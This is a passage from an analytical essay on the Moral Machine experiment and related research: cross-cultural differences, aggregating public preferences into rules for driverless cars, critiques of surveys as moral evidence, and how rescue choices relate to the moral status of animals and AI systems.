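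Some of this variation was associated with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. The researchers suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and that seeming untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The correlations were higher among the Asian countries, at 0.95 and 0.93, but the published significance levels imply that there were only six. Even so, the link with relational mobility is more useful than a contrast between East and West, because it offers a reason why two Asian countries might differ.

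The study also illustrates how small samples can create apparent national differences. The gap between Switch and Loop seemed to vary a lot between countries with few respondents, but was about the same small size in countries with many. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with many respondents, so those national differences are probably real.

The researchers conclude that the shared order probably reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a later paper, objects that they have no evidence for this. The objection seems fair, because a norm against pushing people to their deaths could exist in all 42 countries for reasons that have little to do with how the mind works. The sample was also skewed in much the same way as the Moral Machine's. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled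 in a questionnaire, 75% were men and 73% had been to college.

The order has nevertheless held up better than the percentages. Bago and colleagues divided their 45 countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, and in all three, people found a sacrifice less acceptable if it required personal force, such as a push. In the Western cluster, this effect was stronger when the harm was also a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this in the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive.

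In both these studies and the Moral Machine, preferences tend to point in the same direction nearly everywhere but vary in strength from country to country, although the three clusters suggest the reverse at first sight. The best-supported result is therefore the shared direction, which is also the result a biased sample is least likely to have distorted.

### A country is not a person

None of this measures how much people within a country differ. The International Social Survey Programme, in which national research institutes ask the same questions, has now provided figures on this for attitudes to AI. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries.

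On average, 57% of adults were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, choosing 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. About half were uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them, and about 60% worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. Worry about jobs ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, but differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest was variation among people in the same country.

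That figure is an intraclass correlation:

variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share of variation that lies between countries would be 1 if everyone in a country agreed and only countries differed, and 0 if every country had the same average. The observed value, 0.06, is very close to 0, but national averages still differ. By the usual formula for yes-or-no answers, a value of 0.06 around an average of 57% means that about 46% of people are uncomfortable with driverless cars in a country one standard deviation below the average, and about 68% in a country one standard deviation above it. That 22-point gap would matter to a carmaker deciding where to launch, but knowing which country someone is from would help rather little in guessing that person's opinion.

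The 93% probably overstates how deeply people in the same country disagree, because variation within countries also includes careless answers and answers that people would have given differently on another day. But the variation between countries may include differences in how the surveys were run, since the institutes used different methods and collected the data at different times between late 2022 and early 2026.

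The same is true on a smaller scale in the Moral Machine's data. Based on the shares in the table above, a randomly chosen Chinese player and a randomly chosen American player would make the same kind of choice in an age dilemma about 58% of the time. Only the American would spare the young in 24% of pairs, and only the Chinese player would in 17%. Someone who assumed that the American favoured the young would therefore be wrong in about four in ten of the pairs that disagreed.

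Reading a group's average as the view of its members is a form of the ecological fallacy. So is assuming that a correlation between countries holds among the people within them. Individualistic countries favour the young more, but an individualist in Osaka may not favour the young more than a collectivist next door. Among people within Japan, the correlation could be zero or negative. To find out, researchers would have to measure individualism and moral preferences in the same people.

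*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) analyses the Moral Machine's data without this mistake. In its model, each respondent has their own moral principles, expressed as weights for the features of a dilemma. The weights of people in the same country come from a common distribution, whose average represents the group norm and whose variance represents how much members differ from the norm and from one another. The model estimates each person's weights and the country's distribution together. It found noticeable differences between individuals even among respondents from Denmark, a small country with a reputation for consensus. A cluster analysis uses only the averages, so it would have placed Denmark at the same point whether or not Danes agreed with one another.

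### "The Eastern view of AI minds"

A survey of several countries might find that people in Asia are more inclined than people in Europe to think that an AI system could have a mind or matter morally. The Moral Machine's clusters can't support reporting this as an Eastern view, or as part of a broader difference in moral outlook between East and West. The clusters come from choices about car crashes, in which no machine could be a victim, and there is no particular reason why countries that agree about pensioners and jaywalkers should agree about AI.

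The East is also a mixed group. The Moral Machine's Eastern cluster combines Japan with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, countries whose religious and philosophical traditions have little in common on what can have a mind. The Philippines is in the Southern cluster. Bautista and colleagues report that Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery, while the Philippines had the highest level of concern on all three questions. A survey could find that Asia is enthusiastic or fearful depending on which of these countries it included.

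Suppose that 40% of people in Eastern countries and 30% in Western ones said that an AI system could be wronged. If the two groups were the same size, region would account for about 1% of the variation in answers. Most people in both regions would not have said that an AI system could be wronged, so on the simplest reading East and West would agree. Standardised scores would hide this, because with only two groups they always come out as +1 and −1, whether the gap is ten percentage points or one. Publishing each country's raw percentages alongside the share of variation that lies between countries would show readers both the size of the gap and how little it helps predict any one person's answer.

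## From public preferences to rules

Moral Machine players spared the young in about three quarters of the age dilemmas. Someone who reads this might conclude that people would accept cars that do the same, that a government would be entitled to require such cars, or that saving the young is right. People often run these conclusions together, but they put the survey to different uses:

- A forecast predicts what people will buy, tolerate or protest against.
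- A mandate gives a rule democratic legitimacy, on the ground that the public chose it.
- Moral evidence supports the claim that a rule is right.

A survey can be useful as a forecast even when the public is mistaken, because a carmaker needs to know about a coming boycott whether or not it is justified. It can also provide a mandate, since voters are entitled to the tax they chose even if it is a bad one. But it is moral evidence only if people's answers tend to track what is right.

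### What the researchers claimed

The *Nature* paper mostly predicts how the public will react to rules for driverless cars. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but that people will buy and tolerate the cars only if they find the rules palatable. If policymakers give children no special status, the researchers expect a "strong backlash" that will "inevitably occur" the day a car sacrifices children.

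The Moral Machine results can't show that any public reaction is inevitable. Players chose who would die, but nobody asked them which rules they would tolerate or how they would react to a real death. In the 2015 surveys, people had already approved of a car they did not want to buy, and Bigman and Gray found that most people wanted cars to ignore age when they were given that option. Awad and colleagues themselves expect that preferences may change once cars have killed identifiable people.

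In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) suggest that a rule putting jaywalkers at a disadvantage would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain, where players had a weaker preference for sparing legal crossers. On their chart, though, the national effects range only from about 0.25 to 0.45, so players nearly everywhere spared the legal crossers in roughly 62% to 73% of such dilemmas. Players in the latter three countries favoured legal crossers only a little less than the Dutch did, which is weak evidence that the rule would anger people there.

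Awad and colleagues come closer to claiming a mandate at the end of the *Nature* paper, where they welcome the chance for people to settle questions of right and wrong "as a community" and then build machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". They were more cautious in the 2020 article, writing that the regulation of ethical trade-offs "should be left to policy experts, rather than resolved by referendum". They add in a footnote that the responses alone are not enough to inform the programming of cars. Here they concede a good deal to Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), whose letter to *Nature* was titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

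In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues do leave the public one direct role, which is that experts who cannot agree may use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker. They add that experts who reject those preferences should be ready to explain why. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, mention a similar arrangement for kidney donation, in which researchers adjusted a matching algorithm so that participants' views about who should receive a kidney helped to break ties.

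Neither text claims that the majority's choices are right because the majority made them, but calling the three strongest preferences "building blocks" for machine ethics encourages that interpretation. Other researchers have gone further than either text.

### Learning a voting rule from the clicks

Three members of the Moral Machine team helped design a system to turn players' choices into decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which used choices by 1.3 million players. A version was public by September 2017, more than a year before the *Nature* paper, so the two projects overlapped. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, instead treats the voting system as a later step into prescription, published a month after the *Nature* paper, and reports that Awad described the experiment's original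 purpose as purely descriptive.

The system works in four steps, as *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) also sets out:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A learning algorithm fits a model to each person's choices.
3. The system combines these models into a single one.
4. When a new dilemma comes up, a voting rule uses the combined model to choose an outcome.

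Each person's model is a list of weights, and it gives every outcome a score:

score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Each *x* is a feature of the outcome, such as the number of children who survive, and each θ is the weight that the person's choices imply for that feature. If someone's weights are 3 for a child and 1 for an adult, saving one child scores 3 and saving two adults scores 2, so the model predicts that this person would save the child. Noothigattu and colleagues combine the models by averaging the weights across people. The car would then score each outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

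The theoretical part of their work concerns which voting rules are acceptable. One outcome "swap-dominates" another if every ranking that puts it ahead is at least as common among voters as the same ranking with the two outcomes swapped. A sensible rule should then not choose the dominated outcome over the dominating one. This condition concerns how votes are counted, so a rule could satisfy it even if all the voters were prejudiced.

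LaCroix quotes Noothigattu and colleagues as proposing to automate decisions "even in the absence of such ground-truth principles". That is an argument for a public mandate: if nobody can establish which outcome is right, the car should do what people would choose. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system's decisions are "credible", not that they are ethical. The strength of the mandate therefore depends on who voted and how the system combines the votes. It is weakened both because the players were volunteers and because the system averages their votes.

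### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer and colleagues studied what averaging does to people who disagree with the majority. In their model, a minority makes up a share α of the population, and everyone within a group has the same weights. A group's weights can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 whose direction shows how much each feature matters relative to the others. With A for the majority and D for the minority, the average points in the direction of

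(1 − α) θ_A + α θ_D

Suppose the two arrows are an angle φ apart, and that the outcomes a car might face vary evenly in every direction. The groups then disagree about a share φ/180° of all dilemmas. The average arrow lies between theirs, at an angle β from the majority's, where

tan β = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The average overrules the majority in a share β/180° of all dilemmas, and those are the ones the minority wins. So the minority gets its way in β/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

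| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

A minority gets nearly its proportional share when it disagrees mildly with the majority, but much less when it disagrees deeply. If the two groups want exact opposites, the minority gets nothing, because the average then points in the majority's direction.

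This assumes that everyone is honest. If people know how the system works, the majority can do better by exaggerating. When a 30% minority's weights are at 90° to the majority's, the majority can report weights tilted about 25° from its true ones, away from the minority's, and the average will exactly match the majority's true weights. The minority can't counter this, because its honest answer already pulls the average as far as it can. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost opposed, there may be no stable outcome.

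Moral Machine players had little reason to exaggerate their preferences, since few can have expected their answers to affect how real cars behave. That would change if a government announced that it would use future answers to program its cars. A campaign to skew the results could then spread online, just as the game did.

The phrase "tyranny of the majority" in the paper's title is a little unfair to averaging, which treats the minority better than ordinary voting does. If the two groups voted on every dilemma, the majority would win every dispute, even if everyone were honest. Feffer and colleagues note that taking the median weight for each feature has the same defect, although no individual could manipulate the median by lying. They also consider choosing one person at random and following that person's weights. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying,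 but economists have long objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else.

Another possibility is to share influence over a long series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps the models separate and lets them vote in each round. It tests this on the Moral Machine's data, with one model per country and 100 rounds, but warns that the results do not show that such models are fit for real use.

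All these methods protect people who hold a minority opinion, which is different from protecting the people who might die. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly over the young. A fairer voting rule would help the young because they have votes, but it would not help the dogs and cats in the game, which have none.

### Agreement with the average as a test of ethics

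In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a measure of how well a system performs on it. Researchers have used the Moral Machine in this way for language models, from Ahmad and Takemoto's comparison in 2024 to the 2026 work on scaling laws, by measuring each model's distance from the human averages. The comparison is harmless as a description, because it is interesting to know whether chatbots choose as people do. It becomes a moral claim when a smaller distance counts as better behaviour. The argument is then:

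1. On average, people prefer a certain outcome in a dilemma.
2. The outcome people prefer on average is the right one, or the best available guide to it.
3. So a system that chooses this outcome is behaving ethically.

LaCroix rejects the second step. He argues that such benchmarks use survey data as a proxy for moral facts, and calls this a category mistake because moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. Philosophers vary the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, then try to explain the change. Foot did this with the tram and judge cases in order to study abortion. On LaCroix's reading, her distinction explains these intuitions if someone has them, but it can't be used to mark anyone's answer right or wrong.

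LaCroix's claim seems too strong for some of the Moral Machine's scenarios, such as those that set a group against the same group plus extra people. A model that regularly killed the larger group without some other reason to would be wrong on almost any moral view. But agreement with the public is a good test in these cases only because there are independent reasons to think the public is right. LaCroix allows for this in a footnote, saying that dilemmas could validate a system if philosophers had already established the correct moral theory.

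An anti-realist, who thinks there are no objective moral facts, could reply that social acceptability is the closest measurable thing to ethics. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it misses his objection, which is that researchers measure a sociological fact and present it as something else. For example, a carmaker could advertise a car as "ethical" when tests had shown only that it agreed with some group of people on average. Reporting the score as "agreement with Moral Machine players" would address much of his objection.

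Kim and colleagues argue more generally that facts about what people prefer cannot imply what anyone ought to do without a moral premise. They find one such premise, that machines ought to reflect the values people are observed to have, unacceptable on its face, because whole societies have condoned slavery. They also note that the Moral Machine left out race. If it had included race, a system trained on the answers might have learned racial bias. Leaving race out was a moral choice that the experiment's designers made before collecting any answers, so the values in even this dataset did not come from the public alone.

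Surveys can still matter once the moral premise is in place. Suppose a principle forbids exposing people to risks they would reasonably refuse. Whether they would refuse a particular risk is a factual question that a survey may help answer. Kim and colleagues similarly propose using ethical principles to set the conditions an action must meet, and observation to check whether it meets them.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose giving public opinion a larger role. Paulo and colleagues cite their proposal as a sensible way to combine public opinion with moral theory. It builds on reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Savulescu and colleagues make this a collective exercise, with the Moral Machine as their test case. They use survey results to inform deliberation, which aims for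 coherence between public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles, rather than to set policy directly. They give the results more weight where reasonable people disagree.

The preference for executives over homeless people would probably not survive this process. Hardly any moral theory supports it, and players most often chose equality when they had a slider. The preference for the young would have a better chance because of the argument that a child has more life left to lose, though it conflicts with the principle that all lives count equally. The filter is the weak point, because if ethicists may discard every public preference that conflicts with their principles, the survey can affect only the questions those principles leave open, which makes it much like the tie-breaker.

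### Harris's case against the "Moral Machinists"

The philosopher John Harris wanted to discard the whole project, which he called useless and naive in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). Paulo and colleagues answer him point by point.

Harris first argues that the law already forbids what the Moral Machine assumes is allowed. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder, rejecting their plea that they had to kill and eat their cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. More than a century later, doctors who knew that separating conjoined twins would kill the weaker one could operate only after a long and careful legal process. Harris concludes that a poll cannot settle in advance whom a car may kill.

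Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and in a democracy almost any majority preference may become law if it does not violate the constitution. They add that English law has loosened somewhat since the twins' case, and that German law would treat the sailors differently. In Germany, someone who kills to escape an immediate danger to their own life may act illegally but go unpunished, because the law cannot demand that people sacrifice themselves. Above all, the sailors faced an emergency, whereas a legislature that regulates cars sets a general rule for situations it can foresee.

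That last difference could equally count in Harris's favour. The excuse exists because people in mortal danger can't be expected to obey the law, and an engineer who writes the rule at a desk is in no danger. Paulo and colleagues worry that a law without such a rule would let two people die when the car could have saved one, and suggest that states may have a duty to prevent this. But in the Moral Machine only one group dies whatever the car does, so the argument does not apply to the dilemmas the players faced.

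Harris also denies that players' choices measure public morality. He thinks a society's morality grows slowly out of its history, literature and experience, while the game collected "ill informed, unconsidered preferences, given instantly and thoughtlessly". He adds that majorities can be wrong, and compares the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

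Paulo and colleagues accept that majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of cases swayed philosophers too, and no level of expertise seemed to protect them. Some political philosophers, such as David Miller, think a theory of justice must depend partly on what people believe about justice. If moral relativism is true, moral truth depends on a group's beliefs or practices, so public opinion matters a great deal.

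These replies show that asking the public is legitimate, but they do much less to show that a quick click is good evidence. If philosophers are as easily swayed as everyone else, that is a reason to trust their intuitions less, not to trust the players' more. Even a relativist could hold that moral truth depends on a society's considered beliefs, which the game did not collect. Harris's objection is a strong one against treating the clicks as moral evidence, but it has little force against using them to forecast public reactions, because people can boycott a car for thoughtless reasons.

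### What German rule-makers did

In 2017, before the Moral Machine's results were published, an ethics commission appointed by the German government issued a code for automated driving. Four years later, Germany passed what Paulo and colleagues call the first comprehensive law on self-driving cars. The code and the law agree with the players on some questions and reject their choices on others:

| Question | Moral Machine players | Ethics code, 2017 | Law, 2021 |
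|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals? | Humans | Human life comes first (rule 7) | Human life has the highest priority |
| More lives or fewer? | More | Reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable (rule 9) | No explicit rule on numbers |
| May age or sex count? | Favoured the young and, slightly, women | No (rule 9) | No weighting by personal characteristics |

Awad and colleagues say that rule 9 takes no clear stance on sacrificing the few to save the many. The rule in fact contains conflicting guidance, because it also forbids setting victims off against one another. Awad and colleagues think it is useful to know that the public would strongly support saving more lives. Under their later proposal, public preference could break the tie here, since the experts had left the matter open. The experts had reached a definite answer on age, so the public's preference would not have decided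 that question.

Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's founders, does not object to trusting specialists, but he regrets that German citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. That is a reasonable complaint about procedure, but it does not imply that the commission should have allowed cars to favour children.

There is no sign that Germany or any other country has based a rule on the Moral Machine's data. German legislators had access to the *Nature* paper by 2021 and still ruled out the preference for the young. If the predicted backlash comes, it will start in Germany, but the prediction remains untested. Paulo and colleagues consider the German regulation of dilemmas still ambiguous, which seems right, because the law excludes certain reasons for choosing between two people without saying how a car should choose.

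### Responsibility, and the crashes that happened

In *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) argues that the experiment drew attention away from shared responsibility, including in partially automated cars, where a human driver must still stay alert. In her view this was foreseeable, because it was "baked into" the design of the questionnaire. Players could say only what the car should do, not that the manufacturer should have fitted better brakes, that the car had been going too fast, or that a regulator should have kept it off the road.

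In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues explain that they deliberately left out the option of driving slowly and stopping safely, so that players could not escape the dilemma. They agree that speed and safe driving are critically important. They also tested whether hearing about such dilemmas made people trust driverless cars less, and found no evidence that it did. That result doesn't answer Zvolenszky, whose concern is what people discuss. But her claim that the Moral Machine displaced debate about responsibility is a causal one, and it needs evidence. The experiment may have brought in people who would otherwise not have discussed driverless cars.

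The best-known crashes support her view of which questions matter. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to LaCroix, the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and it made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. It never settled on classifying her as a pedestrian, so it did not weigh her life against anyone else's. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company, Uber. The game left out this kind of division of responsibility. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi also failed to recognize what had happened, and it dragged her as it tried to pull over.

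Dilemmas may still occur. Awad and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often human drivers face them, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed. But driverless taxis have carried passengers for years, and public argument about them has mostly concerned detection, speed, supervision and honesty after a crash.

Public preferences could also enter the software at a less dramatic point, when the car interprets what it sees. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, asked people how bad it would be for a car's vision system to mistake one thing for another. Suppose the system is 60% sure that it sees empty street and 40% sure that it sees a dog. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected harm of assuming "street" is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and that of assuming "dog" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The car should therefore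 act as if there were a dog, even though street is more likely.

The usual method in computer vision picks the most likely answer, which in effect treats every mistake as equally bad. Engineers who use it have therefore already chosen an unusual set of values, even if they never think about ethics. Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 proposals for better values between June 2019 and November 2020, and found clear differences between people who took a passenger's perspective and people who took that of someone outside the car. The team, which included employees of the Volkswagen group, neither recommended using the results in cars nor advised against it.

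Awad and colleagues describe a similar problem for whole fleets. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, and someone has to decide which is fairer. As they acknowledge, the Moral Machine's data cannot settle that choice, but regulators could at least realistically put it to the public.

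### "Most people deny it, so it should have none"

Suppose a good survey finds that most people think no AI system has moral status, and someone concludes that neither the law nor individuals should treat AI systems as having it.

The survey would be useful for forecasting public reactions. Legislators who proposed to protect AI systems could expect resistance, and a company that gave its chatbot the right to end abusive conversations might have to explain its decision. The forecast could still be wrong, because people may support a specific protection while denying that AI systems have moral status. Someone who thinks a robot feels nothing may want to ban torturing lifelike robots because of what it does to the torturer.

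The case for a mandate is harder to judge. Legislatures have to decide what the law protects, and in a democracy they may reasonably listen to the majority. But one reason to accept a majority decision is that the losers had a vote and can try again. If the majority denied protection to an AI system that did have moral status, that system would lose the most without ever having had a vote. Calling it fair to exclude AI systems from the vote because they have no moral status assumes the answer that the poll was supposed to justify, and insisting on including them assumes that they do have moral status.

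Animals and young children are in a similar position, and majorities make laws about both. People generally accept this because adults can represent their interests, but people already agree that animals and children have interests, while they disagree about whether AI systems do. Using public opinion as a tie-breaker would make this problem worse. Experts disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, so the decision would pass to the public, many of whom benefit from systems that they can use, alter and delete without worrying about harming them.

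A chatbot, unlike a dog, can answer when asked whether it has feelings. But its developers train it on human writing and can train it to say yes or no, so its answer may reflect their choices more than any feelings it has. Giving AI systems votes would also favour whoever could run the most copies.

The survey is evidence about AI moral status only if people tend to be right about it. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much this matters. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Nobody knows whether people are right more or less than half the time when they judge AI systems. Their judgements are also not independent, because they have seen the same films and read the same company statements.

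People who deny that AI systems have moral status may hold the factual belief that no AI system can suffer, or the moral belief that an AI system's suffering would not count even if it could suffer. Public opinion is arguably evidence about the moral belief. The widespread conviction that it is wrong to torture a dog for fun is a good starting point for ethics, and reflective equilibrium would treat it as one. But a poll is little evidence about whether AI systems can suffer, just as it would be little evidence about whether lobsters feel pain. Relativism does not change this, because a relativist can say that a society decides whether suffering matters, but can hardly say that it decides whether a creature is in pain.

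A survey could ask about the moral belief directly, by asking whether it would be wrong to make an AI system suffer if it were able to suffer. People who said yes but denied that AI systems have moral status would be relying on a factual belief, so new evidence could change their conclusion without changing their values. Readers would miss this if the survey reported only that most people deny moral status to AI systems.

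Zvolenszky's complaint also applies to surveys of AI moral status. Asking whether a machine has moral status puts all the attention on the machine and leaves out what developers owe the public while nobody knows the answer, who should pay for finding out, and whether companies should build systems whose status is unclear.

### What a deliberative forum could add

Feffer and colleagues doubt that better voting rules can reconcile deeply conflicting values, and call for ways for people to discuss and debate those values. One established format is the citizens' assembly, for which organisers select a group that resembles the population. Members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Unlike Moral Machine players, members can ask for information, reject the options on offer and give reasons.

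Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, held in 2016 and 2017, is an instructive case because it also concerned a being that could not take part and whose moral status is disputed. Over five weekends, 99 citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. They recommended a much more liberal law, and about two thirds of voters backed removing the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. The process gave the new law a stronger mandate than a poll could have, but it did not settle the moral status of the fetus.

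An assembly on AI could improve on a poll. Members with no opinion would have a chance to form one, and asking all members the same questions before and after the assembly would show how firm their first answers were. They could consider the factual and moral questions separately. They could also recommend something between full moral status and none, such as cheap precautions worth taking even if there is only a small chance that a system can suffer.

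The organisers would still have a good deal of power, since they would choose the experts and briefing papers that members depend on. Choosing someone to speak for the AI systems would be especially awkward. Their developers know the most about them but have a commercial interest in the answer, and an independent advocate would have to argue for interests the systems may not have. The assembly could at least hear an advocate make that case, which respondents to an online survey do not.

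## Whom people spare and what has moral status

The comparison between humans and pets was the only one in the Moral Machine that came close to a question about moral status. Players saved the humans about 80% of the time (an AMCE of about 0.6), though the preference was much weaker in the Southern cluster than in the other two.

Players' choices about whom to save are a poor guide to how much moral status they grant to pets. Replacing the dogs and cats with robots would therefore not reliably show how much status people grant to machines.

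### What the pet dilemmas measured

Three players might disagree about how much a dog's life counts. One thinks it counts for nothing, another thinks it counts a tenth as much as a person's, and the third thinks it counts nine tenths as much. All three would save one person rather than one dog. Because the two sides always had equal numbers, the three players' choices would look the same.

The other 20% of choices are no easier to interpret. Some players may have decided based on whether the people were crossing on red or whether the car had to swerve to save them. Awad and colleagues found that men were about nine percentage points more inclined than women to spare the humans. We can't tell from the clicks whether the women valued the animals more or gave more weight to something else in the scene.

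The Southern cluster's weaker preference for sparing humans over pets might mean that players there valued pets more. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain it, since that would have weakened their other preferences too, and several of those were unusually strong. But the people in a pet dilemma could be any of the eighteen human characters, including criminals, homeless people and pensioners. Southern players favoured the young and people of high status more than other players did, so they may have saved the dog more often when the alternative was an old man or a homeless person. Comparing pet dilemmas with different human characters would test this.

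The ranking of single characters raises the same problem. Awad and colleagues based this ranking only on the random dilemmas with a lone character on one side, and compared each kind of character with an ordinary man or woman. Players spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult, and a lone cat 16 points less often. The cat ranked last, just below the criminal, who ranked below the dog.

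The 16-point gap looks small beside the 80–20 split in the pet dilemmas partly because the lone character often faced a larger group, which many players would have saved whoever was on the other side. The ranking does not come from direct contests between criminals and dogs, so it does not show that most players would kill a criminal to save a dog. Still, players gave up the criminal more readily, presumably because they thought he deserved rescue less. Few people would conclude that a criminal has less moral status than a dog, and it would be wrong to torture him or to experiment on him without his consent.

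### Status, degree and priority

Two beings can have moral status to different degrees, if the interests of one count for more than similar interests of the other. Priority is about whom to help when not everyone can be helped. Status affects priority, but so do guilt, family ties, promises, the chance of success and the number of lives.

Guilt alone can outweigh the number of people saved. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism* (3,752 participants in total), people judged a robot's decision to rescue one innocent accident victim more favourably than a decision to rescue two people who were to blame for the accident. If rescue priority measured moral status, the innocent person would need more than twice the status of each guilty person.

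A parent who rescues their own child from a lake before a stranger's child can still believe that the two children matter equally. The Moral Machine did not test the effect of family ties. Awad and colleagues write that making the characters relatives or spouses had no strong effect in their earlier surveys, but those surveys included only Americans.

People may also save things that have no moral status. During a power cut, a hospital might keep a refrigerator full of vaccine running instead of one patient's ventilator, if the vaccine would save hundreds of lives. A survey that recorded only the choice would rank the refrigerator above the patient. Attachment can mislead in the same way. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a news release from Radboud University, describes soldiers who mourn robots that clear mines. The soldiers may feel that a robot mattered for its own sake, or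 they may miss it because it kept them alive.

In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), the philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to devise a rescue without these complications. A hospital loses most of its power, and a senior doctor must choose which of two patients to keep on life support. Later, the doctor must choose between the surviving patient and the hospital's AI, which can converse like a human being and is begging to stay on. Sparrow proposes that machines will have achieved the moral status of persons when the second choice is a dilemma about as difficult as the first. He stipulates that nobody urgently needs the patient's expertise and that the hospital can manage without the AI, so neither choice leads to further deaths.

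Even with these precautions, the test detects only a very high degree of moral status. Sparrow accepts that moral standing comes in degrees, with fish below dogs and dogs below great apes. In a later discussion, he counts something as a person only if killing it would be no less wrong than killing a healthy human adult. A machine could therefore fail the test and still matter as much as a dog. The test also depends on whether saving the machine would sometimes be reasonable, which counting people's choices cannot settle. Sparrow thinks machines will fail until they have expressive bodies and faces, because he ties personhood to responses such as grief, remorse and sympathy.

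In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, the legal scholar Kamil Mamak (2021) also separates a robot's moral status from its priority in a rescue, and works out what several moral theories imply. If status depends on capacities such as sentience or intelligence, a robot with the capacities of an insect should come after a human, but one that surpassed humans might come first. Kant held that people should treat animals well only because cruelty to them hardens people towards one another. A Kantian could condemn cruelty to robots for the same reason, yet always save the human. Other philosophers base a robot's status on its relationships with people, and Mamak finds it unclear whom they would save.

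### How people trade humans against animals

Varying the number of humans and animals at stake gives a better idea of how much weight people give to each. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021) used a dilemma with two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs. Each boat had between one and 100 passengers, and participants chose which boat to save or answered "can't decide". Almost all the adults chose to save one person over 100 dogs, while 71% of the children, who were between five and nine years old, chose to save the dogs.

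In a second study, participants said which boat "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. Children favoured humans somewhat more when asked this way, though still less than adults did, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. What children would do may therefore differ from what they think is right. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola et al., 2025) also found that children in Western samples favoured humans less than adults did.

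Wilks et al. defend trade-offs as a way to measure moral status. They point out that someone may love animals and dislike people but still feel uncomfortable saving an animal over a person, and that separate ratings let people give every being a high score. This is a good argument for using trade-offs to compare degrees of status. But Wilks et al. also suspect that many adults would save a puppy over a boat carrying ten serial killers, and in that case the trade-off would measure something other than moral status.

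Someone who would save one person over 100 dogs can still think it seriously wrong to beat a dog, and be willing to pay a good deal to prevent it. Taken literally, the choice implies that a dog's life is worth less than a hundredth of a person's, but it is compatible with giving dogs quite strong protection in other situations.

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people favour humans because humans have more advanced minds, using six studies with 2,217 participants. One study compared chimpanzees with people who had severe mental impairments, and another used extraterrestrials whose species had either advanced or basic minds. Most participants put humans first even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. More advanced minds did raise a being's priority, but this effect was stronger for animals than for humans.

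Caviola and colleagues treat a choice to save one individual as a sign that the participant sees it as morally more important, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. Many participants thought that members of every species should put their own kind first, so an extraterrestrial should save another extraterrestrial before a human. Someone who believes this treats species rather like family and need not think humans are worth more. Other participants did consider humans superior in an absolute sense. Asking only whom a human should save does not distinguish these two views. Moral Machine participants were not asked even that, because a car made the choice.

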